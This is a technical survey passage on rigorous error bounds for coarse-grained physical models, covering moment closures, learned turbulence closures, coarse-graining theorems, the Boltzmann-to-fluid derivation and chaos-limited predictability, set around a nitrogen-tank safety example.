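More moments make the bound tighter. For example, E[*x*²]E[*x*⁶] ≥ E[*x*⁴]² also holds for every distribution, and it gives a lower limit on *m*. (By coincidence this limit is exactly the closure's answer.) Similar inequalities for higher moments give these results:

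| Highest moment used | Proven range for *m* |
|---|---|
| E[*x*⁴] | 0 to 1.367 |
| E[*x*⁶] | 0.607 to 1.367 |
| E[*x*⁸] | 0.607 to 1 |
| E[*x*¹⁰] | 0.841 to 1 |

A good bound on an average can give a poor bound on the probability of a rare event. The same relations give E[*x*⁸] = 5*m* + 7/4, which is at most 6.75 because *m* is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that *x* lies outside the range from −3 to 3 is therefore at most 6.75/3⁸, or about 1 in 1,000, while the true probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If leaving that range counted as harm, and the limit were the tank's 1 in 100,000, these moments would not be enough to prove the system safe.

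### Bounds that need no closure

A computer can do this for much larger problems. Kuntz, Ottobre and colleagues (2016), in *Bounding stationary averages of polynomial diffusions via semidefinite programming*, treat every moment up to a chosen order as an unknown, so the exact steady-state relations become linear equations. The average of a squared polynomial can't be negative, which constrains a matrix built from the moments. Semidefinite programming, an efficient type of optimisation, then finds the largest and smallest values of the desired average that satisfy all these conditions.

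One test of the method used an equation with a similar cubic term, in which the random kicks grow with the variable. Moments up to order 4 gave no bound on the mean. Going up to order 5 placed the mean between 0.4133 and 0.8283, and going up to order 13 narrowed that to between 0.6377 and 0.6428. Computing 40 such bounds took about ten seconds. Nobody has shown that the upper and lower bounds must meet in general, but each bound is valid either way. The modeller has to prove separately that a steady state exists and has finite moments.

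Chemical reactions between small numbers of molecules have the same closure problem. If two molecules of one kind must meet to react, the rate depends on the square of their number, so the equation for the average number contains the average square. *Dynamic Bounds on Stochastic Chemical Kinetic Systems Using Semidefinite Programming* (2018) notes that several groups independently found rigorous steady-state bounds for networks of these reactions, and extends the method to bounds that change with time. *A Convex Approach to Steady State Moment Analysis for Stochastic Chemical Reactions* (2017) reports from experience that networks of three to five kinds of molecule need moments of order 6 to 12 for useful bounds.

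The amount of computation rises steeply with the size of the network. Five kinds of molecule have 6,188 moments up to order 12, and ten kinds have 646,646. *Acceleration of Moment Bound Optimization for Stochastic Chemical Reactions* (2026) makes the matrices smaller by using the fact that each reaction links only some of the moments. *Rigorous bounds on the stationary distributions of the chemical master equation* (2017) shows that raising the order never loosens the bounds, but they may stop improving, and the moments can grow so fast that the solver becomes numerically unstable. The theorem behind the bounds is rigorous, but a bound computed by the solver is proven only after someone accounts for rounding errors.

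Doering and Constantin found a way to bound a turbulent flow's average dissipation, the rate at which it turns its energy into heat. *The background method* (2021) explains how it works. The method starts with any steady "background" flow that conserves volume and is at rest at the walls. The next step is to track the energy of the difference between the real flow and this background. That energy stays bounded, so its average rate of change over a long time is zero, which gives an exact formula for the average dissipation. If a certain quadratic expression in the difference is never negative, the formula gives an upper limit on the average dissipation that depends only on the background. The last step is to look for the background that gives the lowest limit.

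These bounds are rigorous, because they follow from the fluid equations with no assumption about the small eddies, but they are loose. According to *Improved variational principle for bounds on energy dissipation in turbulent shear flow*, the earlier bounds were considerably higher than measured values. A better version of the method lowered them by about 16 per cent, to 27/32 of their previous values, for very fast flows. The method bounds only a long-term average over the whole flow, not brief local peaks.

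Engineers who need an uncertainty range for a particular wing or turbine often use Reynolds-stress perturbation, which starts from the rigorous fact that the mean square of a fluctuation can't be negative in any direction. This restricts the possible stresses, as *Turbulence Modeling in the Age of Data* (2018) describes. *Quantifying structural uncertainty in the BHR model for variable-density flows* (2019) gives the numerical limits. If we scale the stress by the energy of the turbulence and subtract the part that is equal in all directions, its diagonal entries lie between −1/3 and 2/3, and the others between −1/2 and 1/2.

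The engineer then reruns the simulation with the modelled stress pushed to its extremes, where the fluctuations lie along one line, spread equally over a plane, or are equal in all directions. The first two states can each have two extreme alignments with the flow, so *An uncertainty estimation module for turbulence model predictions in SU2* (2018) uses five simulations and takes the range of their results as the uncertainty.

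This range is a useful sign of how sensitive a prediction is to the closure, but it isn't a rigorous bound, so a certificate can't rely on it. The limits on the stress are true at any single point, but the five runs don't cover flows in which the stress is near one extreme in some places and near another elsewhere. The method also keeps the model's estimate of the turbulent energy, which may be wrong. Matha and Morsbach (2023), in *Improved self-consistency of the Reynolds stress tensor eigenspace perturbation for uncertainty quantification*, explain that engineers reduce the perturbation because solvers can become unstable at the extremes, and that the common way of reducing it can produce stresses they didn't intend.

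### Closures learned from data

Researchers now often train a neural network to supply the missing terms. They run a detailed simulation for a short time, average it onto a coarse grid, and train the network to predict the effect of the lost detail from the coarse state. To test the network in isolation, they give it true coarse states and compare its output with the right answer. In a coupled run, however, the network's output changes the coarse state that the network receives as its next input.

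*Discovery of Sparse Invariant Subgrid-Scale Closures via Dissipation-Controlled Training* (2026) concludes that a closure's strong results in isolation do not indicate that it will be stable, or necessarily accurate, in the coupled run. *Online learning of subgrid-scale models for quasi-geostrophic turbulence in planetary interiors* (2025) reports that, in a model of flow inside planets, closures trained in isolation always led to unstable simulations.

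*A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) explains that small errors carry the coupled model into states that were absent from the training data, where the network may be far less accurate. The training data can also misrepresent the simulation. They are usually based on an idealised way of smoothing the flow, which differs from what the solver's grid and arithmetic do, as Suriyanarayanan (2026) points out in *Deep Learning of Solver-Aware Turbulence Closures from Nudged LES Dynamics*. *RANS Equations with Explicit Data-Driven Reynolds Stress Closure Can Be Ill-Conditioned* (2018) shows that the flow equations can greatly magnify errors in a learned stress if the solver treats it as a fixed input, and that the problem gets worse at high Reynolds numbers, where viscosity matters less.

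In a 2024 competition, about 700 teams tried to predict how small-scale clouds and storms affect a coarse climate model. The competition scored their models without coupling them to the climate model. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, then built networks based on the five winning designs and one earlier design. They trained each design in five ways, with three random seeds each, and coupled all 90 networks to the climate model.

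Most of the coupled runs were stable over four or five simulated years, a considerable advance for this problem. But the isolated scores were a poor guide to which runs would fail. Extra inputs, including information about earlier time steps, improved every design's isolated scores. With those inputs, the design with the best isolated scores crashed within ten simulated days. Another design drifted badly without the extra inputs but had the smallest temperature errors of all with them. In some cases, two networks differed only in their random seed, yet one finished and the other crashed in the fourth or fifth year, so a three-year test would have missed the problem.

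*From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) describes the first stable ten-year run with a complete learned model of cloud microphysics, the formation and growth of droplets, ice, rain and snow. Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues trained the network on 12 days of a global simulation with a 5-kilometre grid, then ran it in a climate model with an 80-kilometre grid. An earlier version had scored well in isolation but needed substantial changes to run stably when coupled to the climate model. They imposed physical constraints, such as preventing negative masses of water or ice, and repeatedly tested the coupled model. They also added examples of extreme changes to the training data, but too many of these made the coupled model unstable again.

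The resulting climate was about as realistic as the conventional model's, and its long-term errors were not systematically smaller. The ten stable years are good evidence that the constraints work in today's climate, but they do not bound the error in states that were absent from both the 12 days and the ten years.

Brolly traces part of the problem to the memory and noise that closures leave out. In tests on a simplified model of large-scale flow in the atmosphere and ocean, networks trained to predict only the next two-hour step became unstable during 100-year runs. Training over longer stretches, so that the network had to cope with its own earlier errors, removed the instability. Deterministic networks needed stretches of at least four days, and networks with a random input needed at least two days.

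Longer training introduced a different fault in the deterministic networks. Suppose the weather a month from now is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and nobody can predict which. A forecast that is always 0 has a mean squared error of 1. A forecast that picks +1 or −1 at random has the right variability, but its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for a mean of 2. Training on squared error therefore favours the constant forecast. Brolly proves that the same thing happens in chaotic systems generally at long lead times, and that other measures of distance from a single outcome have the same effect. The trained model varies too little, which is dangerous for a safety case because such a model will tend to underestimate extremes.

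The remedy is to give the network a random input and score the distribution of its forecasts. The energy score is the average distance between forecast and outcome minus half the average distance between two independent forecasts, and lower is better. In the example, the constant forecast scores 1 and the random one scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so training now favors the right amount of variability.

In the 100-year runs, the error in how energy was distributed among large and small eddies was 0.229 with no closure, 0.056 with the best deterministic closure and 0.0037 with the best random one. These closures greatly improved the long-term statistics of one simulated flow, but the results don't give the per-step error bound that a safety proof needs.

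## When can the error of a coarse-graining step be proved small?

Most proofs that a closure is accurate rely on scale separation, which means that the omitted variables settle much faster than the coarse variables change. The omitted variables then take so many different values in a short time that mainly their average effect on the coarse variables matters. Replacing their actual effect with this average gives a self-contained equation for the coarse variables, which mathematicians call the effective dynamics.

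### A fast variable and a slow one

Suppose a slow variable *x* follows

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *y*,

where *y* is random noise with mean zero and variance 1. The noise forgets its value in a time of about *ε*, while *x* takes about one unit of time to respond:

d*y* = −(*y*/*ε*) d*t* + √(2/*ε*) d*W*.

Averaging replaces *y* with its mean and leaves d*x*/d*t* = −*x*. To find the error, subtract this equation from the full one. The difference obeys the original equation for *x*, starting from zero, so the long-run error is as large as the long-run spread of *x* itself. By Itô's rule, E[*xy*] changes at the rate E[*y*²] − E[*xy*] − E[*xy*]/*ε*. In the steady state this is zero, so E[*xy*] = *ε*/(1 + *ε*). In the same way, E[*x*²] changes at the rate 2E[*xy*] − 2E[*x*²], so the two averages are equal. The standard error is therefore

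√(*ε*/(1 + *ε*)),

or about 0.30 for *ε* = 0.1 and 0.10 for *ε* = 0.01. A tenfold wider separation cuts the error only about threefold. In one unit of time *y* takes roughly 1/*ε* independent values, and the average of *n* independent values shrinks only as 1/√*n*. To bring the standard error down to 0.01, *ε* has to be about 0.0001.

This error is exact, so no cleverer proof can lower it, but a better coarse model can. Instead of dropping *y*, a modeller can replace it with noise that has no memory at all:

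d*x* = −*x* d*t* + √(2*ε*) d*W*.

The new model still can't predict the path of *x*, but it gets the distribution nearly right. Its variance is *ε* instead of *ε*/(1 + *ε*), and its total variation distance from the truth is about 0.023 for *ε* = 0.1 and 0.0024 for *ε* = 0.01. Here a tenfold wider separation does cut the error tenfold. Suppose harm means *x* above 1, and *ε* = 0.1. In the long run, the true probability of harm at any moment is about 4.6 in 10,000. The model with noise gives 7.8 in 10,000, which errs on the safe side, while the averaged equation gives zero.

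Both calculations require *y* to be random and to become nearly independent of its past values quickly. If a verifier uses only the fact that a disturbance stays between −1 and 1, its bound must also cover a disturbance that stays at 1, which pushes *x* to 1 for any *ε*.

In the nitrogen tank, some of the omitted variables change much faster than the plant model's one-second step. A molecule at 6 bar collides about once every 20 trillionths of a second, and sound crosses the tank in about 3 milliseconds. But if the gas is warmer at one end than at the other, heat conduction alone takes hours to even out the temperature, though convection is quicker. The fast collisions and sound waves therefore justify using a single pressure for the tank, but they don't justify using a single temperature.

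### A bound for molecular motion

In real systems nobody hands the modeller a fast variable and a slow one. A protein in water has many thousands of coordinates, and the quantity of interest might be a single angle. Legoll and Lelièvre (2009), in *Effective dynamics using conditional expectations*, proved an error bound for this situation that does not require splitting the coordinates into fast and slow ones beforehand. Their detailed model is the overdamped Langevin equation,

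d*X* = −∇*V*(*X*) d*t* + √(2/*β*) d*W*,

where *X* holds the positions of all the atoms, *V* is their potential energy and 1/*β* is the thermal energy. It describes motion with so much friction that momentum plays no part. Left alone, the system settles into an equilibrium *μ* with density proportional to exp(−*βV*).

The coarse variable is a single number *ξ*(*X*). Its exact equation contains averages over the detail at each moment, which nobody can compute without simulating everything. Legoll and Lelièvre replace them with averages over the equilibrium detail for the same value of *ξ*. This gives an equation for *ξ* alone, with a drift and a noise strength *σ* that a modeller can compute in advance. The theorem has these assumptions:

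- The slope |∇*ξ*| lies between two positive constants, *m* and *M*, everywhere.
- If *ξ* stays fixed at any value, the remaining detail satisfies a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with constant *ρ*. In effect, its relative entropy from equilibrium falls at a rate of at least 2*ρ*/*β*.
- The force on *ξ* changes by at most *κ* per unit of distance as the detail varies at fixed *ξ*.
- |∇*ξ*|² differs from its average *σ*² at the same value of *ξ* by at most a fraction *λ*.
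- The true *ξ* and the effective dynamics start with the same distribution.

Let *H*₀ and *H*ₜ be the relative entropy of the whole detailed system from equilibrium, at the start and at time *t*. Then the relative entropy of the true distribution of *ξ* from the predicted one is at most

(*M*²/4*m*²) (*λ*² + *m*²*β*²*κ*²/*ρ*²) (*H*₀ − *H*ₜ).

A two-variable example with *V* = *x*²/2 + *xy* + *y*²/(2*ε*) and *ξ* = *x* shows the size of the bound. Here *m* = *M* = 1, *λ* = 0 and *κ* = 1. At fixed *x*, *y* is normally distributed with variance *ε*/*β*, so *ρ* = *β*/*ε* and the bound becomes (*ε*²/4)(*H*₀ − *H*ₜ). If *H*₀ is 1 nat and *ε* = 0.01, Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation distance of at most 0.0035. Bringing this bound down to the tank's budget of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ would require *ε* below about 8 × 10⁻⁹.

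The bound never exceeds a fixed value, however long the system runs, so *Some remarks on free energy and coarse-graining* (2010) calls it uniform in time. By also assuming a logarithmic Sobolev inequality for the equilibrium of *ξ* itself, Legoll and Lelièvre prove that the error eventually falls to zero, because the model and the real system approach the same equilibrium.

However, *H*₀ measures how far every atom is from equilibrium, including atoms that don't affect *ξ*. If a million atoms each contribute 0.001 nats independently, *H*₀ is 1,000 nats, and the bound in the example rises from 0.0035 to 0.11. This doesn't happen if the system's detail starts in equilibrium and only *ξ* starts out of it.

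The bound also compares distributions at one moment at a time, while a safety specification usually concerns a whole run. As with the impurity in the nitrogen, a risk of one in a million at any given second stays one in a million over an hour if the same tanks are always affected, but grows about 3,600-fold if each second is independent. A model could therefore match the real tank's distribution exactly at every moment and still be badly wrong about the risk over the hour. An engineer can add up the probabilities for all 3,600 readings to get a valid upper limit, but must then divide the error budget among the readings. Legoll and Lelièvre consider a comparison of whole paths the most relevant in practice.

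### Choosing the wrong variable

The approach was tested on a point that moves in a plane with two valleys, centred on *x* = −1 and *x* = 1. A stiff force keeps the point close to a curved line between them. The test measured how long the point stays in one valley before reaching the other, averaged over 15,000 runs. The obvious coarse variable is *x*, since it shows which valley the point is in. The alternative, *x*e⁻²ʸ, doesn't change when the stiff force moves the point back towards the line.

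| Coarse variable | Coarse equation | Full model | Coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*e⁻²ʸ | effective dynamics | 32.5 | 32.7 |
| *x*e⁻²ʸ | free energy with constant noise | 32.5 | 6.4 |
| *x* | effective dynamics | 31.6 | 24.4 |

The coarse equation in the middle row has the correct equilibrium, but its transitions are five times too fast. Agreement with equilibrium measurements is therefore no evidence that a model gets the timing right. When *x* is the coarse variable, the stiff force acts on it directly, so a stiffer force raises *κ* as fast as *ρ* and the error bound doesn't improve.

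The theorem covers neither variable on the whole plane, because the slope of *x*e⁻²ʸ has no upper limit and the constant *κ* is infinite for *x*. The experiment supports the reasoning behind the bound but doesn't test the bound itself.

### More variables, and momentum

Duong, Lamacz and colleagues (2017), in *Quantification of coarse-graining error in Langevin and overdamped Langevin dynamics*, extended the result to several coarse variables at once. Their entropy bound has the same form,

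*E*ₜ ≤ *E*₀ + ¼ (*λ*² + *κ*²*β*²/(*ρρ*_T)) (*H*₀ − *H*ₜ),

where *E*ₜ is the relative entropy of the true coarse distribution from the predicted one. The constants *κ* and *λ* are versions of the earlier ones for several variables. The new constant *ρ*_T comes from Talagrand's inequality, which limits the distance between two distributions by their relative entropy, and it is at least as large as *ρ*.

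They also bound the Wasserstein distance *W*, the smallest root-mean-square gap that anyone can achieve by pairing outcomes of one distribution with outcomes of the other:

*W*ₜ² ≤ e^(*ct*) [*W*₀² + (4*λ*_W² + *βκ*_W²)/(*ρρ*_T) · (*H*₀ − *H*ₜ)].

Here *κ*_W and *λ*_W limit how fast the drift and the noise strength change as the detail varies while the coarse variables stay fixed. The bound is useful only for short runs, because the constant *c* is at least 1 and the exponential factor is therefore at least 485 million after 20 units of time.

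For the full Langevin equation, which includes momentum and a friction constant *γ*, they prove

*E*ₜ ≤ *E*₀ + *κ*²*βt*/(2*γρ*_T) · *H*₀.

This grows in proportion to time. The matching Wasserstein bound, *W*ₜ² ≤ e^(*ct*)[*W*₀² + (2*κ*²*t*/*ρ*_T)*H*₀], again grows exponentially, with a different *c*. Both bounds require each coarse variable to be a weighted sum of positions plus a constant. For any other choice, such as an angle, Duong and colleagues could not rule out that solutions of the effective equation reach infinity in a finite time.

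If the energy has a stiff part of strength 1/*ε* that doesn't act on the coarse variables, the added error shrinks with *ε* as follows:

| Detailed model | Coarse variables | Relative entropy | Squared Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | weighted sums | *ε*², constant in time | *ε*², exponential in time |
| Without momentum | curved | need not vanish as *ε* → 0 | *ε*², exponential in time |
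| With momentum | weighted sums | *ε*, linear in time | *ε*, exponential in time |

Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by a constant times the square root of relative entropy. With momentum, this bound therefore falls only as √*ε*, so cutting it tenfold requires a hundredfold wider separation.

### Can anyone compute the constants?

Neither group computed these constants for a realistic molecule. Legoll and Lelièvre used what they call "a very formal argument" to estimate how *κ* and *ρ* scale for a simplified energy, but gave no values. Duong and colleagues' scaling results also contain an unspecified constant.

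Duong and colleagues assume that the second derivatives of *V* are bounded. Standard molecular models violate this assumption because the usual formula for the repulsion between two atoms grows as the inverse twelfth power of their distance. A modeller could cap the repulsion at very short distances, but would then have to bound the effect of the cap.

Finding *ρ* is probably harder, because it describes how fast thousands of unobserved coordinates settle and is small if any of them can get stuck. An unnoticed energy barrier of 20 times the thermal energy reduces *ρ* by a factor of roughly e²⁰, or 485 million, and the first bound contains *ρ*². A simulation can reveal such a barrier if the molecule happens to cross it, but a run without a crossing doesn't rule one out. The constants *κ* and *λ* are maxima over all configurations, so samples alone can't give an upper limit on them, as with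 a Lipschitz constant.

A modeller can still use these theorems to judge a coarse variable. A variable is good if, at each fixed value, the remaining detail settles quickly and exerts nearly the same force on the variable however it is arranged. Later work by Legoll, Lelièvre and Olla extends the analysis from single moments to complete runs, but only for coarse variables that are coordinates of the detailed system.

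### From colliding spheres to a fluid

Gases are the case where mathematicians have gone furthest in linking three levels of description. In 1900, as part of his sixth problem, David Hilbert asked for a rigorous route from atoms to the laws of continuous matter. He suggested going through the Boltzmann equation, which describes the density of molecules at each position and velocity. Deng and colleagues completed that route.

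The first link leads from spheres to the Boltzmann equation. Let *d* be the diameter of a sphere relative to the box, *N* the number of spheres and *α* = *Nd*² the collision rate. The theorem takes *d* to zero with *α* fixed, so the fraction of the volume the spheres fill, about *αd*, also goes to zero. The starting positions and velocities are random, and independent except that spheres cannot overlap.

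The Boltzmann equation treats molecules that are about to collide as independent. Two molecules that have collided before, directly or through others, are not quite independent. In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that this dependence is negligible for a short time. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (2026) puts that time at a small fraction of the average time between a molecule's collisions. In the tank, that fraction is less than 20 trillionths of a second.

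Deng, Hani and Ma extended the proof to any time for which the Boltzmann equation has a smooth solution. They began with unbounded space, where the molecules eventually spread out and stop colliding (Kenig 2026, *On particles and waves*). In a box, molecules can meet again any number of times, so they had to show that the harmful patterns of repeated collisions are very unlikely. They proved that groups of up to |log *d*| molecules behave almost independently, which would be groups of about 21 for the tank's value of *d*.

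The theorem depends on the random start. If someone reversed the velocity of every molecule in a gas that had spread out evenly from one corner, the gas would retrace its path and gather there again. Newton's laws allow this even though the Boltzmann equation rules it out. The theorem is consistent with both because a random start is extremely unlikely to produce such an arrangement. It can therefore support a limit on the probability of harm, but not a claim about every arrangement that counts as "normal" in the plant model.

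The second link leads from the Boltzmann equation to a fluid as *α* grows. Mathematicians had proved versions of it earlier, and Deng and colleagues combined them with the first link. They obtain two kinds of fluid:

- The incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations include viscosity and heat conduction. The gas must be nearly uniform, with flow speeds about 1/*α* of the molecules' own speeds. At the tank's collision rate of 23 million, this is of the order of 10 micrometres per second.
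- The compressible Euler equations allow fast flows and large pressure differences, but leave out viscosity and heat conduction.

Both hold only while the fluid equations themselves have a smooth solution.

### Why a limit is not an error bar

A limit theorem establishes that the error vanishes as *d* goes to zero, but an engineer working with a particular gas needs a numerical bound on the error at that gas's value of *d*. For the Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, Deng and colleagues show that the error in the flow velocity is at most a constant times 1/√*α*, plus a term that vanishes with *d*. But they don't give the constant, or the exponent *θ* in the first link's error *d*^*θ*.

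Suppose that the constant is 1 and an error of 10 per cent is acceptable. Then *α* must be at least 100. Over one unit of the fluid's time, the theorem requires *α*² to be much smaller than √(log|log *d*|), so log|log *d*| must be much larger than 10⁸. This makes *d* far smaller than in any real gas. As a decimal, *d* would start with so many zeros that writing down how many there are would take more than 43 million digits.

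The extreme condition comes from the method of proof, not from the gas itself. Deng and colleagues write that weakening it "seems to be hard with our methods". At the tank's collision rate, 1/√*α* is about 0.0002, and engineers have long used fluid equations successfully for such gases.

*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that the derivation yields "a rescaled gas" and "not a true fluid". According to the comment, Hilbert's problem remains open until someone has a theory for all densities and a direct derivation that doesn't go through the Boltzmann equation. This is mostly a dispute about how much Hilbert asked for, since Deng and colleagues claim only the route through Boltzmann's theory. But the objection about density is strong for a layered world model, because the theorem doesn't cover liquids such as the coolant in a chemical plant. Nitrogen molecules at 6 bar fill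 about half a per cent of the tank, whereas neighbouring molecules in liquid water nearly touch. Kenig calls the direct route mathematically harder and reports that progress on it so far relies on extra assumptions, such as artificial random forces on the particles.

*Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (November 2026), which Deng co-wrote, extends the theory from hard spheres to particles that exert forces on each other over a short range. These particles resemble molecules more closely than hard spheres do.

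### What AI-found proofs could add

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), mathematicians at OpenAI showed that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, at the top of this chain, sometimes "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. A certificate that relies on a smooth flow therefore needs a proof that the flow in question stays smooth over the period the certificate covers.

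The most useful proofs for a world model would probably be less famous ones. Mathematicians often write "for some constant *C*" because tracking its value through a hundred pages is tedious and adds little to the mathematics. An AI system that writes Lean could track these values, and the month-long formalisation of the Vlasov derivation shows that such a system can handle a complete argument of this type.

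Explicit constants alone would not make the gas theorem apply to real gases, because its condition on *d* would still exclude all of them. Removing that condition takes new mathematical ideas. AI systems now produce those too, so the present bounds may well improve. But no proof can show that an error is smaller than it really is. In the example with *x* and *y*, averaging at *ε* = 0.1 leaves a standard error of 0.30, and only changing the model would reduce it.

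### Which summaries carry over to another model?

All these theorems start from coarse variables that someone has already chosen. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Natural Latents* (2025), ask which variables would reappear in a different model of the same system. Suppose two modellers make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. One of them wants a guarantee that a variable in her model is a function of the variables in his, whatever those turn out to be. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can have it exactly when her variable is a "natural latent", which meets two conditions:

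- Mediation: once the variable is known, different parts of the system carry no further information about each other.
- Redundancy: each part on its own is enough to determine the variable.

In the tank, the parts could be the left and right halves of the gas. A gauge in either half would show nearly the same pressure. Once the pressure and temperature are known, knowing the exact positions of the molecules on the left barely helps predict those on the right. Any other model that accounts for what the two halves have in common must therefore contain the pressure in some form. A specification written in terms of pressure would then still have a meaning if a later theory replaced the lower levels of a world model.

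Real variables meet the conditions only approximately. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the two parts, *R* a variable that each part nearly determines, and *M* the variables of another model. A standard inequality of information theory gives

H(*R*|*M*) ≤ I(*X*₁;*X*₂|*M*) + H(*R*|*X*₁) + H(*R*|*X*₂).

The left side is the uncertainty about *R*, in bits, for someone who knows *M*. The right side is the information that the two parts still share once *M* is known, plus the uncertainty about *R* that remains after looking at each part alone. If these three terms are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04 bits, at most 0.1 bits of uncertainty remain. If *R* is a yes-or-no variable, the best guess from *M* is then wrong at most 5 per cent of the time.

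Scale separation can make the error terms small. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is a Markov chain with separated timescales, and the point that moves between two valleys works similarly. Suppose we observe the point at two moments, far enough apart for it to settle within its valley but close enough that it rarely crosses to the other. Each observation nearly determines the valley, and given the valley, the two observations are almost independent. If the point has a 1 per cent chance of crossing between observations, and both valleys are equally likely, the second observation leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about which valley the point was in at the first.

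Translating a variable between models does not provide a law for how it changes, so a natural latent still needs an effective equation and an error bound. Average information is also a poor measure of rare harm. If the tank is over its limit with probability 1 in 100,000, learning whether it is over provides only about 0.00018 bits on average. An error bound of 0.001 bits would therefore hold even if the other model contained no information about whether the tank was over its limit.

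## Do chaos and undecidability put some bounds out of reach?

Better proofs and more computing power could tighten many of the bounds described so far. But chaos may stop anyone from predicting some systems beyond a certain time, however good the model is. Mathematicians have also proved that no program can work out a material's large-scale behaviour from its small-scale laws in every case. A guarantee that relied on such a prediction would be impossible.

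### When better measurement stops helping

In an ordinary chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, as they do when the Lipschitz constant *L* is above 1. Suppose an error *x* grows at a rate equal to its own size, d*x*/d*t* = *x*. An error that starts at 10⁻⁶ reaches 1 after 13.8 units of time, and one that starts at 10⁻¹² takes 27.6. Better measurement takes more resources, but it can extend the forecast to any length.

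Suppose that small errors grow faster, relative to their size, than large ones. An example is d*x*/d*t* = *x*^(1/3), where an error starting at *x*₀ reaches 1 after 1.5 × (1 − *x*₀^(2/3)) units of time. That is 1.49985 units for an error of 10⁻⁶ and 1.49999998 for an error of 10⁻¹². No improvement in measurement can extend the forecast beyond 1.5 units. The earlier formula for error growth doesn't apply here, because no finite *L* holds for errors close to zero.

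### Lorenz's argument about the weather

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that turbulent fluids behave like the second equation. Lorenz (1972) gave his reasoning in *Predictability*, a talk on whether a butterfly in Brazil can set off a tornado in Texas. Errors in the large features of the weather double in about three days. If these were the only errors, halving them would add three days to a forecast, and making them 1,000 times smaller would add a month. But errors in the positions of individual clouds double within hours, and after a day or so they cause errors in the large features too. Halving these fine errors would add at most a few hours.

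*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) gives a numerical example of a limit on weather prediction. In the example, a hypothetical model with perfect observations and 10-kilometre grid boxes predicts low-pressure systems 7 days ahead, and errors at each newly resolved scale grow twice as fast as errors at the previous scale. Halving the size of the boxes extends the forecast to 10.5 days, a second halving extends it to 12.25 days, and a third to 13.1 days, but further halvings can never extend it past 14 days.

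Lorenz's own factor was 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, instead of one half. Shen, Pielke and Zeng (2024) reconstruct the sum in *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*. The largest scale contributes 6.7 days and each smaller scale contributes 0.63 times as much as the one before, so the total is 6.7/(1 − 0.63), or about 18 days. All scales smaller than 38 metres, the finest in Lorenz's model, together add less than two minutes.

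Shen and colleagues recalculated the exponent from Lorenz's table and found values from about 0.5 to 2.2 instead of a constant 2/3. They conclude that Lorenz did not establish an upper limit, and trace the familiar figure of two weeks to an older model in which errors doubled every five days. However, even with an exponent of 0.5, each contribution is 0.71 times the one before, so the sum is still finite if the exponent stays at least that high. The recalculation therefore casts more doubt on the figure of 18 days than on whether Lorenz's model has a horizon. Shen and colleagues also point out that the corresponding sum in turbulence theory becomes infinite if it runs over every wavelength instead of over successive halvings of the wavelength. This objection seems weaker, because an error doesn't have to pass through every wavelength in turn.

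For a two-dimensional viscous fluid, mathematicians have proved that the error after a time *T* is at most *L*(*T*) times the initial error, with *L*(*T*) finite, so a small enough initial error allows a forecast of any length. This appears to rule out a finite horizon, but Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, reconcile the two. If small eddies carry enough of the energy, *L*(*T*) keeps rising as a model's resolution improves, until the model resolves eddies so small that viscosity smooths them out. Reaching that resolution is practically impossible for the atmosphere.

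Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations for three-dimensional fluids have a strict finite prediction horizon, and linked the question to the Millennium Prize problem about smooth solutions. Solving the prize problem might not settle this, because a solution that stops being smooth from some special starting state would not show that ordinary turbulence has a fixed horizon. In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) use the title phrase for the finite horizon to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, and describe it as intermittent in the atmosphere. Forecasters can often tell when the weather is hard to predict by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and checking how far they diverge.

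### Noise from single molecules

If *x* starts at exactly zero in the equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*^(1/3), it can stay there forever or start moving in either direction at any time. Even a tiny random disturbance decides the direction, and the size of the disturbance hardly affects how far *x* has moved by time 1.5. Physicists use the term "spontaneous stochasticity" for outcomes that stay random even as the noise causing them shrinks towards zero.

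In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues asked whether the random motion of molecules could have this effect in the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere. Relative to the wind, this noise has a strength of about 2.6 × 10⁻³⁹, so physicists normally leave it out. No computer can simulate the full fluid equations for such a turbulent flow, so they used a shell model, which represents the velocity at each length scale with a single complex number. Each scale is half the size of the one before.

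In their simulations, randomness began in the smallest eddies and spread to larger ones. For eddies wider than about 10 centimetres, the time until an eddy of size *ℓ* became random was

3.4 × *ℓ*^(2/3) / *ε*^(1/3),

where *ε* is the rate at which the turbulence dissipates energy per kilogram of air. With their value of 0.04 in metric units, this gives about 10 seconds for a one-metre eddy. For a one-kilometre eddy it gives 17 minutes, which is a little over three turns of the eddy. Quieter molecules would make almost no difference. Bandak and colleagues estimate that the noise would have to be weaker than roughly e^(−√Re), where Re is the flow's Reynolds number. For this flow that is less than 10⁻⁶⁵⁰⁰.

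They have not shown that real fluids behave like the shell model. If they do, no instrument could push a forecast past the horizon, because nobody can measure every molecule. But the probabilities would still be predictable. In the simulations, they settled to the same values whichever kind of noise started the process.

### How far ahead forecasts reach

Errors in the starting state and the model may limit today's forecasts more than this barrier does. Lorenz blamed the forecast errors of 1972 mainly on incomplete observations of large weather features and on imperfect models. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise suggest that large-scale errors in the starting state may often limit forecasts of weather systems 10 to 1,000 kilometres across.

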